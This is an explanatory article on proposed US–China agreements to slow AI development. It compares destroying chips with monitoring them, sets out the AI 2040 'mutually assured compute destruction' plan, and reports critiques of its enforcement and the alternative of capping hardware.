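Greenblatt himself thinks a well-run comprehensive agreement would probably be better than destruction. Destruction is simpler, and makes the most sense if governments have little time and don't trust each other enough to let inspectors watch how chips are used. It becomes less attractive as monitoring improves.

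Scher and colleagues at MIRI would rely on monitoring, letting existing chips continue to run current AI models in supervised facilities. Outside those facilities, nobody could hold a concentration of more than 16 H100-equivalents. If engineers later developed tamper-resistant controls for the chips themselves, the parties could permit more uses.

That preserves most of the present benefits of AI, but it would let a government resume the halted development sooner. A government that expelled the inspectors would already have its chips installed, powered and connected, whereas if they had been scrapped it would have to build a new stock. This drawback matters more because Scher and colleagues think the halt might have to last for decades. Chips would also wear out over such a long period, so a strict limit on new production would gradually shrink the stock even if no chips were deliberately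 destroyed.

### The AI 2040 plan

In July 2026 Kokotajlo's research group, the AI Futures Project, proposed a very different use of destruction in *AI 2040*, a long scenario it offers as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to slow AI development, and superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. According to 80,000 Hours, the group puts the chance of something like this plan happening at 5% to 20%.

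*Introducing Plan A*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, describes a deal in which countries would keep building chips but put all of them, new and existing, in secure data centers that both sides could audit. Companies would have to publish their research so that everyone could see if someone began a dangerous project. The parties would destroy the chips built after the deal only if the deal broke down.

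Without that provision, a collapse could leave the world worse off than if it had never slowed down. Kokotajlo imagines two countries that agree to stop when they are a year away from superintelligence. If the deal collapses four years later, they have far more computing power and might need only a month. In the scenario, computing power grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. Forethought calculates from these figures that an intelligence explosion would be about 25 times as fast in 2033 and 600 times as fast in 2040, so a year of progress would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

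The plan proposes two ways to carry out the destruction. New American chips would need regular codes from China to keep working, and new Chinese chips would need codes from the United States, so either country could disable the other's chips by withholding the codes. In case someone found a way around this, the United States would also build its new data centers in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada, putting each country's chips within easy reach of its rival. Kokotajlo expects that staff facing capture would destroy their own chips to keep the enemy from using them, and that this would be less likely to start a world war than missiles landing near Washington.

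Both sides would agree to keep some chips in "cold storage". Each side's stored stock would be smaller than the new one and roughly in proportion to what it held before the deal. The plan therefore combines storage with destruction, and the stored chips set the position to which both countries return.

Destruction in a crisis would lack nearly all the checks that inspectors rely on in a planned elimination. Nobody would test the chips or follow them to a shredder, and a chip package fits in one hand, so it would be easy to carry onto a plane. If the stock had grown 100-fold, a demolition that missed 1% of the new chips would leave about as much computing power as the world had before the deal. The codes would help here, since a chip flown out of Mongolia would still need permission from Beijing to run, but only if the lock held against a government with strong reasons to break it.

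### Would anyone press the button?

The plan calls this arrangement "mutually assured compute destruction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutually assured destruction. Forethought argues that the comparison weakens the case for the plan. Nuclear deterrence succeeds when neither side attacks, because each knows that the other would retaliate. In the AI plan, if the United States broke the deal, China would have to attack first, knowing that it would lose its own data centers in return. The fear of retaliation that deters a nuclear attack would also discourage China from acting.

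Enforcing the deal would become harder as the economy came to depend on AI. Forethought points out that destroying data centers would not be enough, since surviving chip factories, or robots able to build new ones, could soon replace the lost chips. By the later years of the scenario, enforcement could mean destroying most of the physical economy. A government might hesitate for several days before doing so, and an intelligence explosion might be over by then.

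Kokotajlo accepts that governments might not carry out the threat. In the interview, he imagines an American president who believes that new safety research has made superintelligence safe, while other countries are only partly convinced. Those countries might decide that the danger was too small to justify ruining their economies, and the United States would go ahead. He still considers that better than the present course, because the world would have had several years to examine the evidence. This is a fair defence of the plan as a whole, but it implies that the threat works only when the other countries are very frightened.

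Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems order the bombing when they detect a violation, with no human approval. That might solve the problem of hesitation, but it would worsen a danger Friedman raises in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, that valuable and deliberately exposed data centers could tempt a rival to seize or sabotage them, or to destroy them during a false alarm. Leaders have time to check a warning when their nuclear forces can survive a first strike, but not when the assets at risk are data centers within easy reach of an enemy.

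### Could the threat serve other purposes?

Either country could also use its power over the other's chips for reasons unrelated to AI safety. The online critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan contains no procedure for settling disputes before either country resorts to that power. In one episode of the scenario, a Chinese company makes a breakthrough that American regulators consider dangerous, and the two presidents bargain and threaten each other until both agree to a ban. The critic doubts that governments would expose their economies to a rival on such terms.

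One of the plan's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and welcomed better ideas. The author argued that even a loose arrangement of open research and mutual vulnerability would improve on the current situation.

The critic also argued that because accelerators have other uses, China might gain by triggering the destruction of both countries' chips if its economy depended on them less than America's. China might also fear that an unstable American president would trigger it for some unrelated reason. No instrument shows that an AI project has become dangerous as clearly as radar shows an incoming missile, so a government could more easily invent or misread a violation.

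Kokotajlo addresses this worry in the interview. He says the proposal deliberately makes destruction costly so that neither country would use it over a tariff or a failed trade deal. A government would accept the damage only to stop something it feared more.

That answer works only if neither country expects the other to suffer more, and in this scenario the United States might expect China to. In a footnote, Forethought reports that the United States would hold 35% of the world's computing power in 2040 and China 20%. Of the computing power in cold storage, they would hold 80% and 8%. Destroying everything outside cold storage would therefore raise the American advantage from less than two to one to ten to one. The United States could be tempted to act to improve its relative position, just as the critic fears that China could because its economy depends less on chips.

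The parties could reduce the temptation by adjusting the cold-storage shares over time, though the United States would have little reason to agree. They could also require evidence of a violation before anyone withheld the codes. But a long procedure would defeat the purpose if an intelligence explosion took only days.

### Not building the chips at all

Forethought's preferred alternative is for countries to agree to stop adding data centers and chip factories and let AI improve slowly through better software. If the agreement collapsed, they would need time to build more hardware before they could race at full speed. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement favours a similar plan to heavily restrict the supply of computing power, and thinks that in many cases this would gain 15 to 30 years on its own.

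Kokotajlo calls the idea "a very reasonable alternative" but sees two main drawbacks. First, nobody can uninvent an algorithm the way a government can destroy a chip. Second, he suspects that new kinds of AI system are riskier than more copies of familiar ones, so he would rather allow growth in hardware than in software. Forethought agrees that relying on hardware is probably safer while the deal holds, but is unsure which approach is better overall.

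It recommends starting with the limit on hardware because that choice is easier to reverse. Countries that later decided they needed more chips could build them, although this would take time. If they had built too many, they would have to persuade the owners, and everyone who depended on the chips, to give them up.
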